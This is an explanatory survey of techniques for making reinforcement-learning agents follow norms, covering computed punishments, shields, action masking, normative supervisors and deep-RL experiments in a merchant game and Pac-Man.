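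In the second test, the order of the norms makes no difference, because a merchant in danger can always unload. The merchant again entered only the area it could not avoid, and unloaded there. In the third test, the merchant left the first tree alone, felled the second once the permission had come into force, and extracted no wood after that. Neufeld and colleagues gave the permission the same weight as the ban, with the opposite sign, instead of computing it separately.

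### Why the lower norm has the larger punishment

In the first test, the higher norm has a punishment of 15.5 and the lower norm has one of 57.5. As with the punishments set by hand, the size depends on what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, so it isn't a measure of the norm's importance. Here, the other norm's punishment also affects that gain.

Neufeld and colleagues don't explain the two numbers, but a simplified version of their map shows how such a result can arise:

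| Policy | Misses the market | Enters danger | Task reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 − r₁ |
| Cross the first area only | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 − r₂ |
| Cross both areas | 0 | 2 | 110 | 110 − 2r₂ |

The ranking selects the middle policy. With a margin of 1, r₂ has to be at least 51 to offset the 50 extra points from the second area. This punishment also makes the first area less attractive, so r₁ has to enforce the higher norm by keeping the merchant from staying at home. The merchant already earns 50 points more by trading than by staying, so r₁ only has to make up the remaining 2 points.

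In the second test, the same ban on dangerous areas needs a punishment of only 2.9, because the norm about unloading already makes such areas unprofitable.

If γ is below 1, discounting adds a strange requirement to the first test. The higher norm is satisfied as long as the merchant arrives before sundown. The next priority is to minimise discounted violations of the ban, which count for less the later they happen. A merchant that followed the ranking exactly would therefore wait near home and cross the dangerous area at the last possible moment, however much income the delay cost it. The punishment of 57.5 may also have to offset the advantage of crossing early. Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which could be avoided by counting violations without a discount.

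### The cost of the computation

Computing the two punishments for the first test took about 2.5 hours on a single processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. The computations for the other tests were easy by comparison, probably in part because only the deadline in the first test adds automaton states to the product MDP. Each additional norm also adds an objective, which makes every operation on the hulls require more computation.

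The computation has to run only once, before training. But in 2026, Neufeld and colleagues judged it infeasible for the arcade game Pac-Man and searched for weights by sampling instead. When they tried sampling on the merchant game, they found different weights but the same policy. This is expected, because the linear program is designed to find only the smallest weights that work.

### Does the weight search need a model?

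Finding the punishments requires a model of the environment, although the merchant can learn without one once it has them. Barrett and Narayanan's published version of convex hull value iteration multiplies each set by the transition probabilities, and Neufeld and colleagues describe their own version as value iteration with extra operations on hulls. The probabilities are easy to supply for the merchant game, because the programmer wrote the simulator and made little of it random, but this would be much harder for a robot in a real building.

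With this model and the hull, the training that follows is hardly necessary. The hull already contains the values of the policy that the ranking selects, so the merchant could use them to choose its actions. The Q-learning in the case studies confirms that the weights produce the intended behaviour, but planning could have done the same.

Learning would be more useful if a designer computed the weights in a simplified model and then trained the agent in the full environment. But the theorem would guarantee the result only for the simplified model. Since the smallest punishments leave almost no margin, a slightly higher price for wood in the full environment could make the merchant fell trees again. The designer would have to choose a large ε and test the trained agent.

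Barrett and Narayanan suggest that their sets can also be combined with methods that learn from experience, as long as the method can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning can. An agent could then estimate the hull without being given the probabilities, so it wouldn't need a model, but the sets would still grow just as large.

### Switching a norm off

Each norm has its own Q-table, so Neufeld and colleagues can also switch a norm off after training by leaving its term out of the sum. They note that the remaining punishments may then have to be recalculated with the linear program, but that the hull stays valid.

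Punishments may need to be recalculated when a norm is switched off, as the toy case with policies A, B and C shows. With r₁ = 71 and r₂ = 0.01, the merchant follows A. If the designer switches norm 1 off, the merchant should follow B, the only policy that keeps norm 2. But B is now worth 100 points and C 129.99, so the merchant follows C and breaks norm 2. The punishment for breaking norm 2 was tiny because it had no effect while norm 1 applied, and now it has to be at least 31.

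Even with the right punishments, the agent's behaviour may not be optimal. Each table contains the value of taking an action once and then following the policy the agent learned while all the norms were in force. For example, a merchant might learn under a ban on felling trees. At a fork, the road to the market is worth 60 points. A detour leads to a tree, but a merchant that obeys the ban has to turn back there, so the detour's value in the table is 50. If the merchant felled the tree and sold the wood, the detour would be worth 120.

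After the designer lifts the ban, the merchant still compares 60 with 50 and takes the road. The value of 50 is based on the merchant leaving the tree alone when it gets there. If the merchant were already at the tree, it would fell the tree, because the reward for extracting is immediate. When a norm is switched off for good, a standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees that choosing actions this way is at least as good as continuing with the old policy, though the new policy may not be the best one.

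The published test of norm change doesn't settle the matter, because it tests the easy case, in which the merchant comes to a tree anyway. The permission in that test begins at a known time, step 15. An optimal merchant might wait beside the first tree until then if the wood were worth the delay, but a merchant that uses only the norms currently in force has no reason to wait.

Further training would correct the tables, but the separate tables were meant to avoid retraining. A better solution is to keep the whole hull, which contains the best way to continue for every set of weights. As Barrett and Narayanan point out, an agent that does this can change its weights while it is running and behave optimally at once. However, it would have to store a set of value lists for every state and action, instead of one number per objective.

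## Checking each action against the norms

An agent that learns from punishments can still break a norm whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the punishment. To prevent this, a designer can add a separate program that checks the available actions before each step and lets the agent choose only from those that comply with the norms. However, an action that complies may still lead to a violation several steps later, and sometimes no action complies.

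### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call such a program a shield. Their shield blocks any action that would break a rule immediately or could make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and should learn to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To protect the valve, the controller must keep it open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second at all times.

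A program computes the shield before training:

1. It translates the rules into an automaton that enters an error state at the first violation.
2. It combines this automaton with an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that specifies which observations can follow which actions. For the tank, the abstraction contains little more than the two ranges of flow.
3. It treats the result as a game. The environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks an action.
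4. It finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.

At every step, the shield allows only actions that keep the game inside the winning region. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield does not let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring 94 litres up to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank holding only 3 litres.

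The abstraction contains no probabilities and can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do. If it does, Alshiekh and colleagues prove, the agent keeps the rules both during and after training. The guarantee no longer applies if the tank springs a leak that the abstraction leaves out. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next.

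The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, it can be punished for proposing an unsafe action that the shield replaced, so it learns about violations without committing them. The shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

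Shields rely on a winning region, which is a weakness when they enforce norms. If the merchant can only move toward the market and every route passes through a dangerous cell, the winning region for "never in danger" is empty, and the shield permits no action. Like the joint formula Φ, the shield also can't rank unloading above fighting.

This kind of shield also treats a remote risk the same as a certain accident. Probabilistic shields, such as those of Jansen and colleagues (2020), tolerate some risk. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes them as blocking an action only when the probability that it leads to an unsafe state exceeds a certain level. To calculate that probability, the designer needs to know how likely each outcome is, not just which outcomes are possible.

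### Formulas about the past

Computing a shield can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, avoid the game altogether. For each action, the designer writes a formula about the past that states when the agent may take it. The formulas use the operators "previously φ" and "φ since ψ". For the tank, they amount to this:

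- The controller may open the valve if the level is at most 93 and, in case the valve is closed, it was also closed at the two previous steps.
- The controller may close the valve if the level is at least 4 and, in case the valve is open, it was also open at the two previous steps.

A program can evaluate such a formula using only the current labels and the truth values of the formula's parts at the previous step. The computation per step is therefore proportional to the formula's length, regardless of how long the agent has been running. Varricchione and colleagues prove that these masks can express the same constraints as shields, and that the agent can still learn any optimal policy that satisfies the constraints.

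The saving requires the designer to look ahead and put the numbers 93 and 4 into the two formulas, whereas a shield would calculate them. Varricchione and colleagues also assume that the formulas always allow at least one action, so the method does not cover situations in which every action breaks some norm.

### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies*, check actions with a logic made for norms instead of temporal logic. They had introduced this normative supervisor a year earlier. At every step, it builds a defeasible deontic theory, which has four parts:

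- facts about the current state
- constitutive rules, which define what counts as what
- regulative rules, which contain the obligations, prohibitions and permissions
- a superiority relation, which settles which of two conflicting rules prevails

A permission is written as a "defeater", which can cancel a prohibition but cannot create an obligation. It therefore cannot turn into a bounty the way a permission in a restraining bolt can.

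The theorem prover SPINdle derives obligations and prohibitions from the theory. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each food pellet it eats, plus 500 for eating them all. It loses a point for each move. Two ghosts move at random, and Pac-Man loses the game if either catches it. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. In the test maze, eating ghosts accounts for 800 of the maximum 2,170 points.

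The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and the "vegetarian" norm forbids this only for the blue ghost. Eating a ghost is not itself one of Pac-Man's actions, which are north, south, east, west and stop, so constitutive rules define when an action counts as eating one. The rules are cautious because Pac-Man cannot know where a ghost will move next. An action counts as eating a scared ghost if the ghost is in the cell where the action would take Pac-Man, or one step away from that cell.

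### One decision in vegan Pac-Man

The supervisor records every violation. In one recorded case, both ghosts are scared, one directly east of Pac-Man and the other just around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop. For instance, if Pac-Man is at (5, 3), the ghosts are at (6, 3) and (4, 4).

1. The supervisor translates the positions into facts and adds that both ghosts are scared.
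2. It applies the rules about range. Going east leads into the first ghost's cell. Going west leads to (4, 3), one step from the second ghost. Stopping leaves Pac-Man one step from the first ghost.
3. Each action therefore counts as eating a ghost, and the prover derives a prohibition on all three.
4. Since no compliant action is left, the supervisor looks for the least bad one.

For this last step, the supervisor scores each action. It assumes that the action is obligatory, counts the rules that apply under this assumption and subtracts the number of rules that the assumption defeats. It returns the actions with the highest score to the agent, which picks one by its Q-value. The researchers took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

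The researchers then added a contrary-to-duty norm: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must be standing still. Going east or west now breaks both norms, while stopping breaks only the vegan one, so the supervisor recommends stopping. However, the score weights all rules equally, so a designer who writes one norm as two rules may unintentionally double its influence.

### Results in the large maze

Each test consisted of 1,000 games. The "hungry" agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" agent could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it had learned to avoid them all.

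| Agent | Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 7 | 60 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 5 | 15 |

With the vegan norm, the hungry agent ate about 98% fewer ghosts and won almost as many games. Its average score fell by about 398 points, about 340 of which were points for the ghosts it no longer ate. The vegan test is not very demanding, because the safe agent ate only 67 ghosts without any norm. The vegetarian test is more informative, because the same hungry agent left the blue ghost alone and kept eating the orange one without being retrained.

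### When one step is too short

Neufeld and colleagues proved that the vegan norm leaves Pac-Man without a compliant action in only two situations: when scared ghosts block both ways out of a corridor or corner, and when Pac-Man is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. Nearly all the recorded violations happened when Pac-Man was caught between two ghosts. The supervisor can forbid the last step into a ghost, but it did not forbid the earlier steps into the corridor because they didn't break the norm.

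The same can happen to a car whose route leads along a private road that it is not allowed to enter. At the entrance, the supervisor directs the car to turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must break a rule whichever way it goes, although a different turn a few streets earlier would have avoided the problem.

A designer can add norms to try to keep the agent out of such situations. In a "cautious" version, Pac-Man may not enter the cells with power pellets, so the ghosts never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in this version, but it won only 13.9% of its games, even though it doesn't need the power pellets to win. The ban created four new places where ghosts could trap it. The learned policy also kept ranking the move into the blocked cell highest. The next best action was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man waited next to the cell, in some games until a ghost caught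 it.

A shield checks further ahead, but it has to guard against the worst moves the ghosts could make. It would stop Pac-Man from eating any power pellet if the ghosts could then corner him, however unlikely that was. A probabilistic shield could allow a small risk of this, which suits ghosts that move at random.

### Learning from the supervisor's verdicts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* presents norm-guided reinforcement learning, which gives the agent foresight without a model of the environment. During training, the supervisor supplies a second reward instead of removing actions. This reward is negative when the agent takes a forbidden action and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function for its task and another for compliance. An action that leads into a trap gets a low compliance value even if it is harmless in itself, because the penalty for the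 later violation spreads back to the actions that led to it.

The designer can combine the two Q-functions in a weighted sum or rank compliance first. The paper proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best for compliance. If the penalty is 10 instead of 1, every policy's expected total penalty is ten times as large, so the policies' ranking stays the same. In a weighted sum, the size does matter unless the designer adjusts the weight to match, and it also matters in a restraining bolt.

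The test used a tiny maze of five by three cells with one ghost. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. They defined eating a person as not benevolent and a blue ghost as a person, which had the same effect as the vegan norm. After 9,000 games of training, the agents played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Supervisor active in the test? | Games won | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | no | 68.5% | 851 |
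| Ordinary Q-learning | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 142 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 1 |

Here, unlike in the large maze, the supervisor alone made the agent play much worse. Norm-guided training alone left 142 violations. Adding the supervisor removed all but one, so most were avoidable, and the agent had not learned the best policy that the theory describes. The remaining violation occurred when a ghost ran into Pac-Man just as Pac-Man ate the power pellet.

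In the large maze, the agent could not store a table of Q-values, so it estimated them from a few features of the game, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The weighted version ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 21 with it. The version that ranks compliance first never left its starting cell, where it could not break the norm. The original features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour, so a permission to eat blue ghosts had no effect until the researchers added a feature for each ghost.

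### Counting violations

Judging each action only as forbidden or not fails for contrary-to-duty norms. When Neufeld trained the merchant this way with the pacifist norms, it took the right route but fought the bandits in the dangerous area it could not avoid. Every action there breaks the norm against being in danger, so the merchant got the same penalty for fighting as for unloading its goods, but kept the goods if it fought.

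Neufeld's extension changes how the supervisor detects violations, then counts how many each action involves. The older version derived prohibitions on single actions, which does not work if there are several ways to fulfil an obligation. Suppose a merchant under attack must negotiate, and both unloading and singing count as negotiating. The older translation makes both actions obligatory, but the merchant can do only one thing at a time, so the theory contradicts itself. In the new version, the prover receives the chosen action as a fact. A violation occurs if the prover can show that something is obligatory but not that it is the case. Unloading and singing then both comply, and fighting does not.

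The agent now chooses an action in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the best compliance value.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations at the current step.
3. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest task value.

With this rule, the merchant unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. On another map, where avoiding the second area would have forced it through two other dangerous areas, it entered the second area and unloaded there. A supervisor that checks one step at a time would have kept it out of that area and sent it into the other two.

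Neufeld proves that the policy minimises the expected discounted number of non-compliant steps. That total does not include the count from stage 2. If two routes are equally long, one with a single step that breaks five norms is therefore better than one with two steps that break one norm each. Stage 2 affects the choice of action only when two actions have exactly the same compliance value, which is rare with noisy estimates.

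### Planning a departure from the learned policy

Adam and Eiter's policy fixes (2025) and OFTEN-DEEPRL, a method from the same year, plan ahead. They leave the learned policy in place and use an abstract model of the environment to find a plan that follows the norms and departs from the policy as little as possible.

A plan can be better than a filter, as the example of the car on its way to the private road shows. The filter allows the car to enter the one-way street, and at the end of it the car has no compliant action. A planner with a street map can have the car turn one junction earlier and then rejoin its usual route. The car does not have to learn a new policy and can still use most of what it has learned about driving.

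Unlike norm-guided learning, planning lets the agent avoid the trap without first falling into it. But someone has to supply the model, and a plan can only avoid problems that the model includes. If the map does not show that the street is one-way, the planner makes the same mistake as the filter.

### Speed, deadlines and training

The supervisor has to consult its prover before every action. In the vegan tests, this took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and the search for the least bad action took about 46 milliseconds. These delays hardly matter in a single game but add up over thousands of training games. Neufeld therefore calculates in advance how many violations each action would cause under every combination of the labels that the norms mention. For the merchant, building this table took about half a second, and using it cut training time by more than 99%. The program has to rebuild the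 table when the norms change, whereas the original supervisor can apply new norms at the next step.

Deadlines are a problem for the supervisor because its logic has no temporal operators. A programmer can store a fact from one step to the next, as Neufeld and colleagues did to record that Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A similar fact could record whether the merchant has visited the market. But the supervisor would detect the violation only at sunset, too late for the merchant to prevent it. A shield could send the merchant to the market in time if its abstraction included the distances and the time of sunset.

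Shields and masks enforce their rules from the first step of training, whereas a norm-guided agent has to commit violations to learn from them. Even with a supervisor, an agent's rewards can work against the norms. In one test, Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts until it had eaten one, after which it could eat more. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, 55 of them in violation of the norm. Under the plain vegan norm, which forbids eating any ghost, it ate 43. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the additional violations to learning, because the rewards for eating permitted ghosts led Pac-Man into situations where it had to eat one. With counts this small, the difference between 43 and 55 could also be due to chance.

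## Norms in deep reinforcement learning

A Q-table needs a row for every combination of game state and norm automata states. The merchant game is small enough for this, but Pac-Man isn't. In a maze with 55 food pellets, there are 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) combinations of eaten and uneaten pellets alone. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for new states from their similarity to earlier ones.

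In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined such networks with normative restraining bolts, which penalize the agent for each norm violation. To their knowledge, no earlier deep reinforcement learning method with explicit norms could handle permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations and conflicts.

### Automaton states as inputs

The researchers used two standard algorithms. One, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes a list of numbers describing the state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Its training uses the same target as ordinary Q-learning but adjusts the network's parameters instead of a single table entry, so each update also changes the estimates for similar states. The agent stores its recent steps and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too alike for stable training.

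Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, learns the probabilities of the actions directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and it limits the size of each change. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising an action's probability from 0.30 to 0.40 in one update brings no more benefit than raising it to 0.36.

Both algorithms need information about which obligations are pending, so the researchers add one input for each state of each automaton. Each input is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. For the merchant's market rule, the inputs for "idle" and "pending" would be (1, 0) at first and (0, 1) once the merchant has been at home. Five norms with three-state automata can multiply the number of rows in a Q-table by 243, but they add only 15 inputs to a network.

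The first version of the agent receives 83 further inputs that describe the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food. The second version learns from images of the screen. The program converts them to greyscale, shrinks them to a third of their height and width, and stacks two consecutive images so that movement is visible. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turn the images into features, and the network combines these with the automaton states before the final layers.

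The punishments change only the reward, so the bolt works with either algorithm. The agent again learns from a single combined reward, because the researchers knew of no standard software for deep reinforcement learning with several objectives. A designer therefore can't switch off a norm after training by leaving out its term. The theorems cover only optimal policies, so they don't guarantee how a trained network will behave, since it only approximates an optimal policy.

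### Six sets of norms

The maze has 5 by 18 cells, two ghosts and two power pellets. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts per game, which account for 800 of the maximum 1,795 points. The researchers tested six sets of norms:

| Norm set | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Eat no ghosts, but eating the blue one is permitted |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
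| Hungry vegan | Both "hungry" and "vegan", with "hungry" ranked higher |
| Hungry vegetarian | The same, but eating the blue ghost is permitted |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | "Hungry" and "vegan", and Pac-Man must give up a turn after eating a ghost |

"Hungry" is an achievement obligation whose deadline is a score instead of a time. Food brings Pac-Man at most 9 points per step, after the penalty for moving, so it needs at least 12 steps to reach 100 points. By then it must have found a power pellet and caught a ghost. Under the hungry vegan set, Pac-Man breaks at least one norm in any game where the score reaches 100. The hungry vegetarian set permits eating the blue ghost, so Pac-Man can satisfy "hungry" without breaking a norm.

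### The car that never leaves the garage

Computing punishments exactly from a ranking would be infeasible in this maze, and Neufeld and colleagues also object to strict rankings. Their example is a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision that the car can avoid by staying parked. Under a strict ranking, no benefit can make up for that risk, so the car stays in the garage and ignores its user. An earlier Pac-Man agent that ranked compliance first likewise never left its starting cell.

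To see this in numbers, suppose the car's second norm is to get passengers to their destination on time, and it has three policies:

| Policy | Collisions per trip | Rides late or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 100% |
| Drive carefully | 0.00001 | 10% |
| Drive fast | 0.005 | 0% |

A strict ranking selects the first policy, although most people would choose the second. It would still select the first if careful driving caused one collision in a billion trips.

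### Scoring policies with powers of b

Neufeld and colleagues let the designer choose a metric for judging whole policies. The one they use weakens the strict ranking. Each norm i has a rank w(i), with larger numbers for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. A policy's score is

(expected task reward) / (highest possible reward) + Σ b^w(i) × (1 − expected violations of norm i / most possible violations of norm i)

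The base b is at least 1. Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that if b is large enough, the highest-scoring policy is the one a strict ranking would select. With a smaller b, a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight decline on a higher-ranked one.

For the car, let avoiding collisions have rank 2 and punctuality rank 1, and leave out the task reward. The table shows how much each policy's score differs from that of staying in the garage:

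| Policy | b = 10 | b = 1,000 | b = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 9.0 | 890 | −9.1 million |
| Drive fast | 9.5 | −4,000 | −4,999 million |

Careful driving scores highest if b is between about 20 and 90,000. Above that range, the car stays parked. Below it, the car drives fast and has a collision every 200 trips. The researchers used b = 10 for Pac-Man, which would be too low for this car. A suitable b depends on how serious and how likely the violations are, so a designer can't carry it over from one task to another.

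The score also depends on how often the agent could break each norm. Suppose Pac-Man can violate a rank-3 norm at each of 100 steps and a rank-2 norm only once per game. With b = 10, violating the rank-3 norm once lowers the score by 1,000 / 100 = 10, while violating the rank-2 norm once lowers it by 100, ten times as much, even though that norm ranks lower.

### Searching for the punishments

The agent doesn't learn from this score. It learns from the task reward minus the punishments, and the researchers use the score to find out which punishments lead to the best policy. They treat each punishment as a setting of the learning program and search for good values with Optuna, a tool for tuning such settings. For each norm set, the search has 100 trials:

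1. The program picks each punishment from the range between 50 and 5,000, guided by the results of earlier trials.
2. It trains five policies with these punishments.
3. Each policy plays 1,000 games, and the program computes the average score with b = 10.

In theory, the search is unnecessary for this particular metric. The score is a weighted sum, so multiplying it by the highest possible reward turns it into the task reward minus a fixed punishment for each violation (plus a constant):

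punishment = b^w(i) × (highest possible reward) / (most possible violations of norm i)

This gives 100 × 1,795 / 1 = 179,500 for "hungry" (rank 2) and 10 × 1,795 / 4, or about 4,488, for "vegan" (rank 1). An ideal learner that did not discount future rewards could use these numbers. But neural networks often learn badly when some rewards are thousands of times larger than others, and much smaller punishments may lead to the same policy. The search tests how an actual learner responds and also works for metrics that are not weighted sums.

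With the vegan norm alone, larger punishments reduced both violations and the game score until both levelled off. The search selected a punishment of 1,637, about eight times the points for eating a ghost. With the hungry vegan set, punishing ghost-eating too heavily made Pac-Man miss the "hungry" deadline more often.

The search takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so training 500 takes about 2,500 hours, although they can run in parallel. The researchers expect the search to handle more norms with modestly more trials, but they have tested at most three norms at once.

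### Sensitivity to b

Changing b does not require new training, because the program can rescore the 100 settings it has already tried. When the researchers did this for the hungry vegetarian set, raising b reduced violations of "hungry" only slightly, while violations of the lower-ranked norm rose sharply. The game score also rose, since Pac-Man ate more forbidden ghosts. Under a strict ranking, this exchange would have been acceptable, but the researchers take the result as evidence for a smaller b. The analysis covers only settings that the search found with b = 10, so a new search with another b might find better ones.

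### Results with game features

The researchers then trained 20 new policies for each norm set and algorithm, and each policy played 10,000 games. They did not reuse the results of the search, because a setting selected for its good results probably owes some of them to luck. Training lasted between 2.5 million and 20 million steps.

| Norm set | Algorithm | "Hungry" violations per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
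|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 (not forbidden) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 (not forbidden) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
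| Hungry vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

Both algorithms learned the vegan norm almost perfectly. Without norms, Pac-Man ate nearly every ghost it could, and with the norm it ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games. The DQN agent's average score fell by 621 points, less than the roughly 740 it had earned from ghosts, because it also won more often.

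The two agents differed more under the vegetarian norm. The DQN agent ate 1.9 permitted blue ghosts per game, close to the maximum of two, but the PPO agent ate only 0.7. The researchers suspect that PPO had more trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. Leaving a permitted ghost alone breaks no norm, but the PPO agent lost about 250 points per game relative to DQN by doing so.

In the hungry vegan set, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost before reaching 100 points. The PPO agent came close, breaking the higher norm in about 4% of games and eating 1.03 ghosts on average. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost after missing the 100-point deadline.

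DQN failed at this conflict. It broke the higher norm in about 41% of games and won only 18%. In most of the games where it complied, it did so only because the game ended before the deadline, a score of 100. It ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most 9% of games. In at least half of all games, it therefore neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which means the game ended first.

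The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search had chosen the punishments for PPO, but DQN had also done much worse in preliminary tests with punishments set by hand. With the additional duty to give up a turn, DQN won 77% of its games and broke "hungry" in only 12%. The researchers don't explain why adding a norm helped. The search chose new punishments for the larger set of norms, and these may have suited DQN better.

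The experiment's contrary-to-duty obligation is to give up a turn, and both algorithms learned it. DQN never broke it, and PPO broke it 0.0032 times per game, or about once for every 340 ghosts it ate.

In the hungry vegetarian set, a second group of punishments halved DQN's violations of "hungry" to 0.08 per game and reduced forbidden ghosts eaten from 0.21 to 0.05, but lowered the score by about 40 points. The search can therefore select a setting even though another is better on both norms. Five policies per trial may be too few to rank the settings reliably.

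### Learning from images

The researchers repeated the tests with a DQN agent that learned from images of the screen. With the vegan norm, it ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, fewer than the agents that learned from features. With the vegetarian norm, it ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as in the earlier tests. Scared ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue, and in greyscale these colours differ only in brightness.

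With the hungry norm, the trained policies on average broke the rule in about 14% of games and won 65%. The best policy broke it in only 7% and won 86%. A designer who deploys a single policy therefore has to test that policy, because its results may be far from the average.

Training on images failed for all three sets that combine "hungry" with a norm against eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to delayed punishment. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, the punishment follows at once. If it doesn't, the punishment comes only when the score reaches 100, and the agent has to trace it back to a ghost it left alone many steps earlier. Until the agent has learned this connection, avoiding ghosts appears better. The researchers suggest giving it intermediate rewards for progress. This technique comes from other work with automata and would need considerable changes to suit norms.

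### Comparison with planning methods

Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with two methods that use an abstract model to plan around violations. One is the policy fixes of Adam and Eiter. The other comes from Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, and it brings such plans into deep reinforcement learning. The comparison uses the results that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published for both methods:

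| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The restraining bolt is clearly better for the vegan norm. For the vegetarian norm, DQN scores higher than OFTEN-DEEPRL but breaks the norm more often, and PPO breaks it slightly less often but scores much lower.

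The agents with restraining bolts also had more training steps. For the vegan norm, a DQN agent trained for 2.5 million steps, and the search that found its punishment used 500 such agents, or 1.25 billion steps. The rival methods take longer per step because they plan, and they need someone to write the abstract model. A designer with a fast simulator and no such model would prefer the restraining bolt, but the comparison doesn't show which method would perform best with equal resources. The comparison also covers only the two simplest norm sets, since both rivals handle only maintenance obligations.

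### When the labels are wrong

The method still assumes a correct labelling function. Even when the Pac-Man agent learns from images, the game supplies the labels, so the network doesn't have to detect whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a learned labelling function would miss some violations and report some that never happened, which could slow training and make the policy worse.

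Missed violations and false alarms both change the effective punishment. A punishment of 240 is enough to offset the 200 points for a ghost, but if the labels miss a fifth of violations, the average punishment falls to 192. False alarms can do more damage. With a punishment of 1,637 and a false alarm at 2% of steps, Pac-Man would lose about 1,960 points to undeserved punishments during a win that takes 60 steps. It would do better to let a ghost catch it at the start and lose 500 points. Errors also matter after training, because the automaton states are inputs to the network. If the labels miss the first ghost, the "hungry" automaton stays pending and Pac-Man has a reason to eat a second one.

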